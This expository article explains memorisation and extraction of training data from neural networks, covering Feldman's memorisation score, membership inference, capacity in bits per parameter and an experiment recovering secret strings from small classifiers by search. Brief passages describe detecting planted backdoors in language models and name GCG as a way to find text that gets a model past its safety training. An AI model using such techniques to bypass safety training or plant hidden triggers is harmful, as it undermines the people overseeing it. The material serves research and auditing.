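# Memorisation in small classifiers and the extraction of what they memorise

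## What do memorisation, generalisation and extraction mean?

Machine-learning systems learn patterns across their training data, and sometimes they also store particular pieces of it. Researchers call this storage memorisation, and they call recovering the pieces from a trained system extraction. For example, suppose someone draws 16 strings of 64 random bits and trains a neural network to answer yes to those strings and no to every other string. A second person is given the trained network, can inspect every number in it, and has to write down the 16 strings.

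No rule connects the strings, so the second person cannot work out one from another. Guessing won't work either, because there are 2^64 possible strings (about 1.8 × 10^19) and a random guess has less than one chance in 10^18 of being on the list. But the network distinguishes the 16 strings from all the others, so its numbers must contain some information about them.

### Inside the network

A network with this job is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "member" and "non-member". One of the simplest kinds is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which takes the input as a list of numbers (one per bit, for a bit string) and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function, to the sum.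 A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Without activation functions, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and a weighted sum that accepts two unrelated strings always accepts some mixtures of them too.

The last layer produces one number, the logit, which is large and positive for a confident yes and large and negative for a confident no. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a logit z into the probability of a yes, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of 5 gives about 0.993.

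The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The trainer feeds in labelled strings and computes the training loss, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right label. Gradient descent then computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way. The trainer repeats this with more examples, often tens of thousands of times. The strings affect the network only through these changes to its weights.

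That last fact distinguishes this case from some similar puzzles. In *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?*, the trading firm Jane Street gave solvers a model file and a sample input, "vegetable dog", for which the network output 0. A student who opened the file saw at once that the weights were all whole numbers. Gradient descent produces fractional weights, so a person must have designed the network by hand.

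### Memorising a label

The word "memorisation" has no settled meaning. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects seven definitions and criticises the many papers that use the word as a synonym for learning or fitting. By its account, one of the seven, "exact memorisation", is the same as a language model's accuracy. Under a stricter definition, which suits the strings better, a network memorises a training example when it stores information about that example that nobody could infer from the others. Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data.

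Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the stricter sense into a number. For a training procedure A, a dataset S and its i-th example, with input x_i and label y_i, the score is

$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where h is a trained network and S^{\i} is the dataset with example i taken out. The probabilities run over the chance elements of training, such as the random starting weights. In words: how often does the network get this example right when it trained on it, minus how often it gets it right when it did not?

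If a hundred networks are trained on the full list, practically all of them accept the seventh secret string. If a hundred more are trained without that string, practically none accept it, because their data contains only fifteen unrelated strings to accept and a great many to reject. The score is the difference between these two rates, so it is close to 1 − 0 = 1. A network might correctly label an ordinary photograph of a cat from a large collection with probability 0.99 if it trained on that photograph and 0.98 if it didn't, because it also learns from thousands of other cats. The photograph's score is then 0.01. A random string labelled "no" also scores near 0, since a network that wasn't trained on it would reject it anyway. So one small network memorises 16 labels and generalises on nearly everything else.

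Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score passes some fixed threshold, such as 0.5. He also ties the score to a familiar quantity. On average over datasets, the mean score across the training examples equals the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on fresh data. A network with 100% accuracy in training and 75% afterwards therefore comes from a procedure with a mean score of about 0.25. (The gap need not be a defect: Feldman's main argument is that good accuracy on rare kinds of input can require memorisation.)

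Computing the score exactly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, as Feldman and Zhang worked out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every image compared the networks trained on it with the rest. Images with scores near 0 included clearly typical ones, and those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. Researchers still use such approximations. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which examines vision networks on scientific data, estimates the score only for the hardest 5% of training samples.

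Feldman's score therefore describes a training procedure and a dataset. Someone who has only one trained network can measure how it treats an example, but cannot see how a network trained without that example would have treated it.

### Memorising an input

A high score also doesn't show that a network has memorised the input itself. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "truck", and a network outputs "truck" for it. The network has memorised the label, but to do this it needs only enough information to tell this photograph from the others, and an odd patch of carpet might be enough. Input memorisation is the stronger condition that the weights hold enough information to determine the training input itself, in this case the pixels.

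With the secret strings, a network that classifies every string correctly memorises the inputs as well as the labels. If it accepts only the 16 secret strings, anyone with unlimited time could recover them by running all 2^64 strings through it. The weights therefore determine the list, which contains about 980 bits of information (16 × 64, less about 44 because the order does not matter). A network that also accepts a few thousand other strings gives less information about the list.

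Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, give a general measure of this stronger kind. They imagine an observer who knows everything about the source of the data but has not seen the dataset X, and ask how much the observer's uncertainty about X shrinks on seeing the model M:

$$I(X;M\mid P) = H(X\mid P) - H(X\mid M,P)$$

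Here P is the full description of the source and H measures uncertainty in bits. Since the observer already knows every general pattern, any information the model adds is specific to the sample. Brown and colleagues prove large lower bounds on this quantity for certain learning tasks. They say that such a bound does not settle whether an attacker with realistic computing power could extract the information, although their simple attacks on small networks trained on artificial data did recover examples.

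There is also little reason to expect that memorised examples can be read off a network's last layer. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, then kept its earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 examples had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. They concluded that most of the memorisation happens before the last layer, though this may not carry over to networks that classify bit strings.

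### Five different tasks

People may want different things from a network that has memorised something, and they have different kinds of access to it. Black-box access means submitting inputs and seeing outputs, as customers of a commercial AI service do. White-box access means having the weights, and it includes everything black-box access allows, because anyone with the weights can run the network.

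**Verifying a candidate** means checking whether the network accepts a given string. This takes one run and a look at the logit, so black-box access is enough. Acceptance does not quite prove that the string was on the list, since trained networks can accept a few inputs they were not trained to accept. Being able to check strings also does not help to find which ones to check.

**Membership inference** means working out whether a given candidate was in the training data. For the secret strings, this is almost the same as verification. For the cat photograph, it is much harder, because a good classifier outputs "cat" for both training photographs and new ones. An attacker has to look for fainter signs, such as an unusually low loss. The strongest attacks also train reference models, some on data that include the candidate and some on data that do not, and compare the target's loss on the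 candidate with the losses of both groups. This uses Feldman's with-and-without comparison to guess whether the target was trained on the candidate. Black-box access to the target is enough if its outputs include scores, but the attacker also needs to know roughly how the target was trained and to have similar data and a lot of computing power.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, paid that price for language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. They trained over 4,000 reference models. The attack beat chance, but under ordinary training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7. (The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is coin-tossing.)

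**Extraction.** In extraction, the attacker has no candidate to test and must produce the content. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, use the word only when a user deliberately gets a model to generate a near-exact copy, and use "reconstruction" for obtaining the copy by any means. Those definitions fit systems that generate text or images, but a classifier outputs only a score. For classifiers, extraction therefore has to mean recovering memorised content by any method, and reconstruction is the type of extraction that computes training inputs from the weights. Reconstruction needs white-box access, but other methods can work with black-box access, for instance by changing a string bit by bit and keeping the changes that raise the logit.

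Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that extracting a training example shows it was in the training data, but that a text can be in the training data without being extractable. For example, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their membership inference attack rated most likely to be training data for a model with 140 million parameters (its adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and 713 of them were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of each text and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. They could extract none of the 713 with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of one success. This model was small and was trained on each text only once, and far more can be extracted from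 other models. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues consider extraction from large language models relatively straightforward and reliable membership inference extraordinarily hard, so neither task is always the harder one.

**Detection** means finding out whether the network has some hidden behaviour at all. The usual worry is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone plants so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The second person in the string game is told at the start that 16 inputs produce a yes, so they don't need to detect anything, but they are no closer to extracting those inputs. In realistic cases nobody supplies that information, and methods for getting it mostly need white-box access. Anthropic, an AI company, reported in 2024 that a simple linear detector, built without information about the trigger, could tell with high accuracy from a model's internal activity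 when a planted behaviour was about to appear. The detector still has to be running when a triggering input arrives. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a modified language model describe the behaviours it has learned. Such a description can be correct without containing the trigger. A failed search for the trigger does not show that the model has no backdoor.

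**Estimating a rate.** This means estimating how often the behaviour would occur, which depends on where the inputs come from. The rate is 16 in 2^64, or about 9 × 10^−19, for uniformly random strings, but 1 for someone typing in strings from the secret list. With black-box access, the obvious method is to sample inputs and count. At a billion random strings per second, the first yes would take about 36 years on average. Estimating rates this low needs white-box methods, which infer the frequency from the network's internals. A correct estimate need not reveal any of the strings, and finding one string shows only that the rate for random strings is at least 1 in 2^64.

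### What the extractor already knows

The person extracting data almost always knows something about it before looking at the network, and this knowledge is called a prior. Suppose the second person learns that each 64-bit string spells an eight-letter English word, at eight bits a letter. A big dictionary has tens of thousands of such words, roughly 2^15, so the person can run them all through the network in moments and recover the secret strings. Of the 64 bits in each recovered word, about 49 came from the prior and only 15 from the network.

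Accounts of successful extraction often don't check whether the model could have guessed the answer without memorising it. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in language models. When an attack fills in a missing part of a training record, a right answer may show only that the model has learned how such records usually look. For example, a language model can guess a person's nationality from their name without having stored anything about that person. They suggest repeating the attack on a model trained without the record. If the attack fails on that model, the first model had memorised the missing part.

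Hartmann and colleagues also point out that tests based on extraction err in the opposite direction, underestimating how much a model has stored, because researchers can count only what known methods extract.

Both errors appear in the legal argument over whether language models contain copies of the books they trained on. Some critics say that extraction relies too heavily on prompts and prior knowledge to be evidence about the model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) replies that when extraction works only with certain prompts, this shows that the stored information is not equally easy to decode everywhere, not that the prompt supplied it. The reply is logically correct, but it does not establish how much the prompt supplied in a given case. For eight-letter words, the prompt supplied most of the information. With truly random strings, an extractor who knows only that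 the bits are random supplies none, so any strings recovered beyond what chance would explain must have been in the network.

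## How much can a network memorise, and when does it generalise instead?

A network can only memorise a list of random strings, because the list has no pattern to learn. Ordinary training data has patterns, so a network might learn those, memorise individual examples, or do both. Until about 2016, researchers usually explained a network's success on new data by its design or by regularisation, which means techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely.

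### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested both explanations by removing the patterns. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained four image classifiers on the relabelled photographs, with regularisation switched off and the other settings unchanged.

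| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

The CIFAR-10 networks trained on random labels fitted those labels almost perfectly, but did no better on new photographs than the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels and got 0.11% right on new photographs. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. The CIFAR-10 networks even fitted images of pure noise.

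This ruled out explanations based only on a network's flexibility, as measured by, for example, its VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. Such a measure has the same value whether the labels are true or random, so it cannot explain why Inception reaches 86% test accuracy when trained on true labels and 10% when trained on random ones. Regularisation is not the main explanation either, since Inception's test accuracy with true labels was 89% with it and 86% without. It does have some effect on memorisation, since Alexnet failed to fit the random labels when Zhang and colleagues turned on weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

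The experiment was about memorising labels, which contain little information. Fifty thousand random choices among ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of Inception's parameters. The photographs take up about 1.2 billion bits uncompressed, while all the parameters together, at 32 bits each, take up 53 million. Pure noise cannot be compressed, so a network that fits 50,000 noise images has memorised the labels without having room to store most of the images.

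### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared how networks learn real data and noise. In one test they trained an MLP for a single pass through a set of real images, and repeated this from 100 random starts. The MLP classified some images correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. When they replaced the images with noise, its accuracy varied between examples only about as much as chance would produce. If networks stored examples one by one, all the examples should be about equally hard to learn, so the result counts against the idea that networks fit real data this way.

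In another test, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples and tracked accuracy on separate, correctly labelled data. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. They also searched for changes to each test image that were too small for a person to notice but altered the network's answer. The share of images with such a change rose sharply as the network went from learning patterns to fitting the random labels, which suggests that it was learning a more complex rule.

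Dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off units during training, made networks slower to fit random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Regularisation therefore affects how fast a network memorises, even though it may not explain generalisation. Enlarging the dataset also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data, as one would expect if new real examples mostly repeat patterns the network has already learned.

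### How many parameters do n labels need?

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any labels to any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction first takes a weighted sum of each input's d numbers, with the weights chosen so that no two inputs get the same total. The inputs now lie at n different points on a line, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The network has n ReLU units, and the j-th unit has a threshold b_j just below x_j. Its output for an input at point x is

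$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(x - b_j,\, 0)$$

The leftmost input activates only the first unit, so its label fixes w₁. The next input activates the first two units and, with w₁ known, its label fixes w₂. Each later label fixes the next weight in the same way. For example, if three inputs lie at 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and labels 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 2, −6 and 10. This network stores very little about the inputs, because each threshold shows only roughly where one of the totals fell.

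To be able to memorise any yes-or-no labelling of n inputs, a network usually needs a number of parameters that grows in proportion to n. There are 2^n possible labellings, so the parameters must hold at least n bits between them. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, twice as many labels need twice as many parameters.

A network can memorise the same data with fewer parameters if each parameter stores more information. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) construct networks that memorise n points with about √n parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. They too place the inputs on a line, far enough apart that the whole-number parts of their positions all differ. They divide the points into about √n groups of about √n each. For each group, they join the whole-number parts in binary into one very long number, join the labels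 into another, and store both numbers in the network's weights. Given an input, the network looks up the two numbers for its group, unpacks them piece by piece over many layers, and outputs the label that corresponds to the matching position.

A network can memorise a million examples with roughly a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each, or about a million bits in total. Vardi and colleagues proved that the trade-off between the number of parameters and the bits in each is unavoidable. To memorise n examples, a network with n^(1−ε) parameters needs about n^ε bits in each weight, for any ε up to ½.

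The saving also requires that the inputs not be too close together. Yang and Yang (2026) recount in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* that a network that must handle arbitrarily close inputs needs a number of parameters proportional to n. For moderately separated inputs, their own construction lets the designer trade depth for width while keeping their product near √n. Bit strings are always separated enough, because any two different strings differ by 1 in at least one position.

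Anyone who knew the design of such a network could read the long numbers from its weights and recover a fingerprint of each input and its label, but not the input itself. The formula of Vardi and colleagues gives fingerprints of 31 bits each for 1,000 strings of 64 bits, less than half the length of each string. The theorem establishes only that these networks exist. Ordinary software stores a weight in 16 or 32 bits, and the proof gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find such an arrangement.

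### Bits per parameter in language models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much networks store after ordinary training. They used transformers, the design behind most language models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704.

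They counted stored bits by compression. A model has memorised a sequence to the extent that having the model makes the sequence shorter to write down. A standard method called arithmetic coding turns a model's predictions into a code, and the code for a sequence x takes about log₂(1/p(x)) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to that sequence. For N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the count is therefore

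$$\text{bits memorised} = N S \log_2 V \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x_i)}$$

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of ½, encoding that token takes 1 bit instead of 11, which saves 10 bits. A model with no information about the sequences gives every token a probability of 1/2,048 and saves nothing. Because the sequences are random, none of the saving can come from general patterns.

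Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps on datasets of many sizes. Models that were large enough memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits levelled off, and the highest number a model reached was its estimated capacity. A line fitted through the models gives 3.64 bits per parameter, the source of the paper's headline figure of 3.6. The plain average over the models in its table is 3.51, and individual models range from 2.86 to 3.94. Doubling the precision of the models' numbers from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the added bits were not used for memorisation.

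When Morris and colleagues changed the sequence length or the vocabulary size, the number of bits memorised differed from the figure's prediction by less than 2% on average. The figure is still a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the best possible weights. They checked whether longer training would increase memorisation much, but their numbers are hard to use because they report about 3.6 million bits for a model described in the text as having 8 million parameters, while in their table that total corresponds to a model with about one million.

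The count also includes only information that shows up in the model's predictions. A language model can usually write out a sequence it has memorised when given the start, but a classifier has no such output and may use its parameters differently. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the same method to small transformers that had to attach random labels to short inputs, and found about 0.785 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 therefore does not hold for all networks, though the tasks and training differ too much to say what causes the gap. At either rate, the roughly 980 bits in a list of 16 secret strings would fit in under 1,300 parameters.

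### When the data exceed the capacity

Once a model trained on random sequences reaches its capacity, the total it memorises stays the same, so it stores less of each sequence on average as the training set grows. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 sequences of 704 bits. If it trains on 51,000 such sequences, it stores about 70 bits of each on average.

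Text is different, because the model can learn patterns that apply to all of it. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated 64-token passages from the web. To exclude general knowledge of language, they counted only the bits a model saved beyond those saved by a reference model trained on much more text. As they enlarged the dataset, the number of memorised bits rose and then fell. Performance on new text got worse as the data approached the model's capacity, and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left to store examples separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing is generalisation. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it.

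Extraction became harder over the same range. Given the first half of a passage from a very small training set, the models could always produce the rest. With large training sets, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for passages outside the training set, so on average the remaining successes came from generalisation. Membership inference remained more effective. In some cases a simple test based on the loss scored 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5, even though none of the passages could be extracted.

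Morris and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts how well this test works from a model's capacity and the size of its training set. Its predictions for larger models were mostly close, although for one model with 124 million parameters it predicted a score of 0.75 and the test scored 0.66. If the formula holds for today's language models, which train on more than 100 tokens per parameter, the test does no better than guessing on an average passage. The stronger attack by Hayes and colleagues beat chance slightly under ordinary conditions.

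These figures are averages, and capacity does not limit how much of any one example a model can memorise. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on far more data than it could memorise, the most memorised passages were those with the rarest words. Most of them contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the collection was mostly English. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. A developer who knows that a training set is thousands of times larger than the model's capacity can conclude that the model has not memorised most of it, but cannot rule out that it has memorised a particular unusual passage.

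### Memorising one random string

Capacity limits how much a network can memorise but does not describe how memorising happens. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) observed the process by training language models of up to 13 billion parameters on a single random string for 100 passes. Each string was up to 1,024 tokens long and used an alphabet of 2 to 26 letters.

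Most of the models went through two phases. In the guessing phase, a model learned which letters the string used and how often, but not their positions. Its accuracy rose to that of a random guess, which is 50% for two letters and about 4% for 26, and levelled off. Two of the models reached that level after about eight passes. In the memorisation phase, accuracy climbed towards 100% as the model learned which letter came next at each position. It learned the positions in no particular order.

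A model that scores 50% on a string made from two letters may have memorised nothing, because guessing between the letters would give about the same score. Speicher and colleagues point out that common measures of memorisation don't account for this. Some models can guess at this level without being trained on the string. Llama2-13B did so because it could infer the two letters from the earlier part of the string.

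The speed of the second phase depended on the string's entropy, the average number of bits per letter. The models memorised strings drawn from a 26-letter alphabet first, even though these contain nearly five times as many bits as strings of the same length drawn from two letters. Two of the models failed to finish memorising the two-letter and four-letter strings in 100 passes. To test whether alphabet size was responsible, Speicher and colleagues kept all 26 letters but made "a" more and more common, which lowers the entropy. These strings also became slower to memorise.

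One possible reason is that low-entropy strings contain many repeats. In a two-letter string of 1,024 letters, any given run of eight letters appears about four times, so the model needs more context to tell one position from another. Capacity was not the obstacle, since the longest string has under 5,000 bits and these models have billions of parameters.

### Which comes first?

Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn patterns first, but in grokking, a well-known exception, a network fits its training data early and starts to do well on new data only much later. Researchers usually study grokking on modular arithmetic, such as division modulo a prime number p, where the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again.

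Song and Ye asked how large a model has to be before it groks. They trained small transformers on half of all the division problems for a given prime and tested them on the other half. Across the primes they tried, models with more than enough room to memorise the training answers still generalised without delay, so grokking does not begin as soon as a model has that room. For p = 113, there are 6,328 training answers, or about 43,000 bits if the answers were random. At 0.785 bits per parameter, memorising them takes about 55,000 parameters.

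The onset of grokking depended on how quickly models memorised compared with how quickly they generalised. Song and Ye measured how many passes each model took to fit random answers with the same information content, and how many to get 99% of the unseen division problems right. Larger models were faster at both, but memorising sped up more steeply with size. Memorising time depended mainly on the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes when the data would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they would fill half. Grokking began near the model size at which memorising became faster than generalising. Over ten primes, the rank correlation between predicted and observed sizes was 0.988, though grokking began at sizes about a third smaller than predicted.

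They also predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This was roughly right, though grokking still occurred at 173, 181 and 191, and failed only at 193, 197 and 199. The evidence is limited to ten primes and one type of task, and their tests of deeper models were inconclusive.

The finding helps to reconcile the earlier results. A network learns patterns first when they are quicker to learn than the individual examples, as they apparently were in the image experiments. A network with room to memorise will not necessarily do so if it can learn a pattern faster, so it is too simple to read Morris and colleagues as showing that models memorise until they are full and only then generalise.

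### Does accurate learning require memorisation?

Two theoretical arguments imply that, for at least some kinds of data, better training could not remove memorisation.

Feldman argued that a learner can lose accuracy by not memorising rare examples. Suppose a collection of 10,000 animal photographs contains 2,000 kinds of animal that appear exactly once. Some of those photographs are useless for future predictions because the kind will never come up again or the label is wrong. Others show kinds that make up perhaps one in 10,000 of all photographs, but the learner cannot distinguish the useful photographs from the useless ones with only one example of each kind. If the 2,000 kinds have an average frequency of one in 10,000, they make up 20% of future photographs, so a learner that does not memorise single examples may lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy. Feldman proved more generally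 that a learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable by at least the number of single examples it does not fit, multiplied by the average frequency of a kind that appears once.

The argument depends on a long-tailed frequency distribution, with many kinds of example that are rare but not vanishingly rare. If kinds that appear once are almost never seen again, memorising them gains nothing. The conclusion that memorising atypical examples helps with similar rare cases contradicted some earlier opinion, as Wei and colleagues note.

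Feldman's theorem is about labels, which a model can memorise without memorising the inputs. Brown and colleagues described tasks in which an accurate model must also store input details that are irrelevant to the answer.

In one such task, the data come in many groups, and the learner has to say which group a new example belongs to. Each example is a long string of bits. All members of a group share the same values at certain positions, and their other bits are random. Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits, of which 100 are fixed within a group. The learner cannot tell from one example which 100 are fixed. A new member will match the stored example in about 550 positions, and a non-member in about 500, give or take 16, which is usually enough to tell them apart. If the learner kept only 250 of the positions, a member would match in about 138 and a non-member in about 125, give or take 8, and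 the learner would confuse the groups far more often. So it has to keep nearly all of each example, although 900 of the 1,000 bits are irrelevant. Brown and colleagues proved that for tasks of this sort, any sufficiently accurate model, whatever its type or training method, holds an amount of information about its training data proportional to the number of examples times their length.

Neither argument implies that anyone can recover the details efficiently. Feldman's argument does not show whether the model contains the inputs at all. Brown and colleagues' argument shows that it does, but not whether a realistic attacker could extract them. Their attacks on small networks succeeded, but their task may be easier to attack than the secret strings. A model that has to recognise new members of a group must respond to inputs that only partly match a stored example, so an attacker's rough guess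 can already produce a useful response. A network that accepts one exact string and rejects its neighbours need not respond to rough guesses at all.

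## Can secret strings be recovered from a small network that recognises them?

In 2026, researchers ran the secret-string puzzle as an experiment. They trained MLPs to accept 16 random strings and reject all others, then tried to recover the strings with several kinds of search and with a second neural network that took the MLPs' weights as input. The outcome depended largely on which strings the MLPs had learned to reject. When these were random, search recovered most of the secrets. When many of them were near-copies of the secrets and the MLP had more than one hidden layer, search recovered few or none.

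The experimenters were interested in how an auditor could find an input that makes a language model do something harmful. No known method does this efficiently for every possible network. They hoped it would be easier for a network trained by ordinary gradient descent, without any rule designed to be hard to reverse, such as accepting only inputs whose cryptographic hash starts with 100 zeros. A list of random strings seemed a fair test because nobody had tried to hide it.

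Nicholas Carlini, then a PhD student at Berkeley who had extracted credit card numbers from a language model, gave some reason for pessimism about classifiers in The Register's *Boffins baffled as AI training leaks secrets to canny thieves* (2018). He said that his attacks needed a model with many outputs and a secret of at most ten to twenty random digits, and that simple classifiers "don't produce enough output to infer if something was memorized". A 64-bit string holds about as much information as 19 random digits, near the top of his range, and an MLP of this kind outputs one number. But anyone who has the network can run it on millions of strings and inspect its weights.

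### Two ways to train the networks

In the balanced regime, half of the strings in every training batch were secrets and half were uniformly random strings labelled "no". In a batch of 512, each secret would appear 16 times on average.

In the near-miss regime, half of the strings were again random. To make the other half, the experimenters repeatedly picked a secret and flipped each of its bits with a small probability. Most of the copies had a few wrong bits and got the label "no", while the few unchanged copies got the label "yes". If three bits flip on average, for example, about 5% of the copies are unchanged, so about one training string in 40 is a secret.

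The near-misses make the task much stricter. A random 64-bit string agrees with a given secret in about 32 positions, give or take 4. A network could therefore accept every string that agrees with a secret in at least 55 positions, about 33 billion strings per secret, and probably make no mistakes on ten million random strings. In the near-miss regime, the same network would make mistakes in every batch.

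The experimenters used one, two or three hidden layers and four activation functions. These were ReLU; ReLU², which squares ReLU's output; a bilinear function, which multiplies two weighted sums together; and SwiGLU, which does the same after passing one of the sums through a smooth curve. Before each layer, RMSNorm rescaled the inputs to a standard overall size. All the networks had about the same number of parameters, so those with more layers had fewer neurons per layer.

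### Did the networks memorise the strings?

The experimenters ran every possible string through the networks and counted the non-secrets whose logit was at least as high as the lowest-scoring secret's. They call this count the halo. If the halo is 0, the 16 highest-scoring strings are exactly the secrets, so the weights determine the list of secrets.

In the near-miss regime, the halo was 0 for every combination of depth and activation function except the one-layer bilinear networks, where it averaged 3.75. In the balanced regime, it was 0 for nine of the twelve combinations and between 2 and 5 for the other three. These numbers are very small compared with the 268 million possible 28-bit strings.

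The length of 28 bits is an inference. The experimenters describe their strings as having 34, 48 or 64 bits, but they also say that each search had about 2% of the computing needed to run a network on all 2^28 inputs, and that random guessing on that budget would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets. That matches 28-bit strings, since 2% of 16 is 0.32. If the strings had 34 bits, the same number of guesses would find about 0.005 of a secret. So the search results and halo counts seem to come from networks with 28-bit inputs, which are much easier to check exhaustively than networks with longer inputs.

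Fully checking a network on 34-bit strings takes 17 billion runs, one for each possible string, and the experimenters did this for two networks before they produced thousands more. For 64-bit strings, a full check would take about 585 years at a billion runs a second. Sampling can't replace it, because a network that wrongly accepted one string in ten billion would accept about 1.8 billion wrong strings, and a test on a million random strings would almost certainly find none of them. The claim that the 64-bit networks memorised their lists perfectly is therefore extrapolated from shorter strings. It is plausible, but if it is wrong, some of the failure to extract the 64-bit secrets could be due to information missing from the networks.

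A lack of capacity cannot explain the failure. The 64-bit networks have three hidden layers of 128 neurons, giving 64 × 128 + 2 × 128 × 128 + 128 = 41,088 weights. The list contains about 980 bits, or roughly a fortieth of a bit per weight. The transformers that Song and Ye trained on random labels stored over 30 times as much per parameter. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for building an MLP, without gradient descent, that stores facts at the highest rate information theory allows.

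Besides memorising the list, these networks also generalise. Training a 64-bit network for 40,000 steps on batches of 512 covers at most about 20 million strings, or one in every 900 billion. The network is generalising when it correctly rejects the others, and the training data don't force it to do so. Another network could fit the same 20 million strings perfectly and still accept billions of others. Extracting the secrets by searching for strings the network accepts relies on this generalisation, since otherwise most of the accepted strings would not be secrets.

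### How the searches worked

Each search looked for strings with high logits, and its budget was equivalent to about 5.4 million runs of the network.

**Hill climbing**, technically called iterated conditional modes (ICM), starts from a random string. The program flips each bit in turn, runs the network, and keeps the change if the logit rises. It goes through the string repeatedly until no single flip helps, records the result, and starts again from another random string. This works well if the logit rises steadily as a string gets closer to a secret. Otherwise the program can stop at a local optimum, a string that scores higher than every string one bit away but isn't a secret.

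Two-bit moves can escape some local optima. When no single flip raises the logit, the program tries flipping two bits at once, testing up to 378 pairs for a 28-bit string. If flipping a pair raises the logit, the program keeps that change and goes back to single flips.

**Gradient then sign** treats each input bit as a number that can take any value. The program repeatedly calculates the logit's gradient with respect to these numbers and moves them all together in the direction that increases the logit. After many steps, it converts positive numbers to one bit value and negative numbers to the other, then uses the resulting string as the starting point for hill climbing with two-bit moves. The network was trained only on bit strings, so its output for values in between may be a poor guide.

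**GCG** (greedy coordinate gradient) is a common method for finding text that gets a language model past its safety training. It uses the same calculation to shortlist the most promising bit flips, then runs the network on the changed strings and keeps the best. The extra runs are necessary because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and flipping a bit is a large one.

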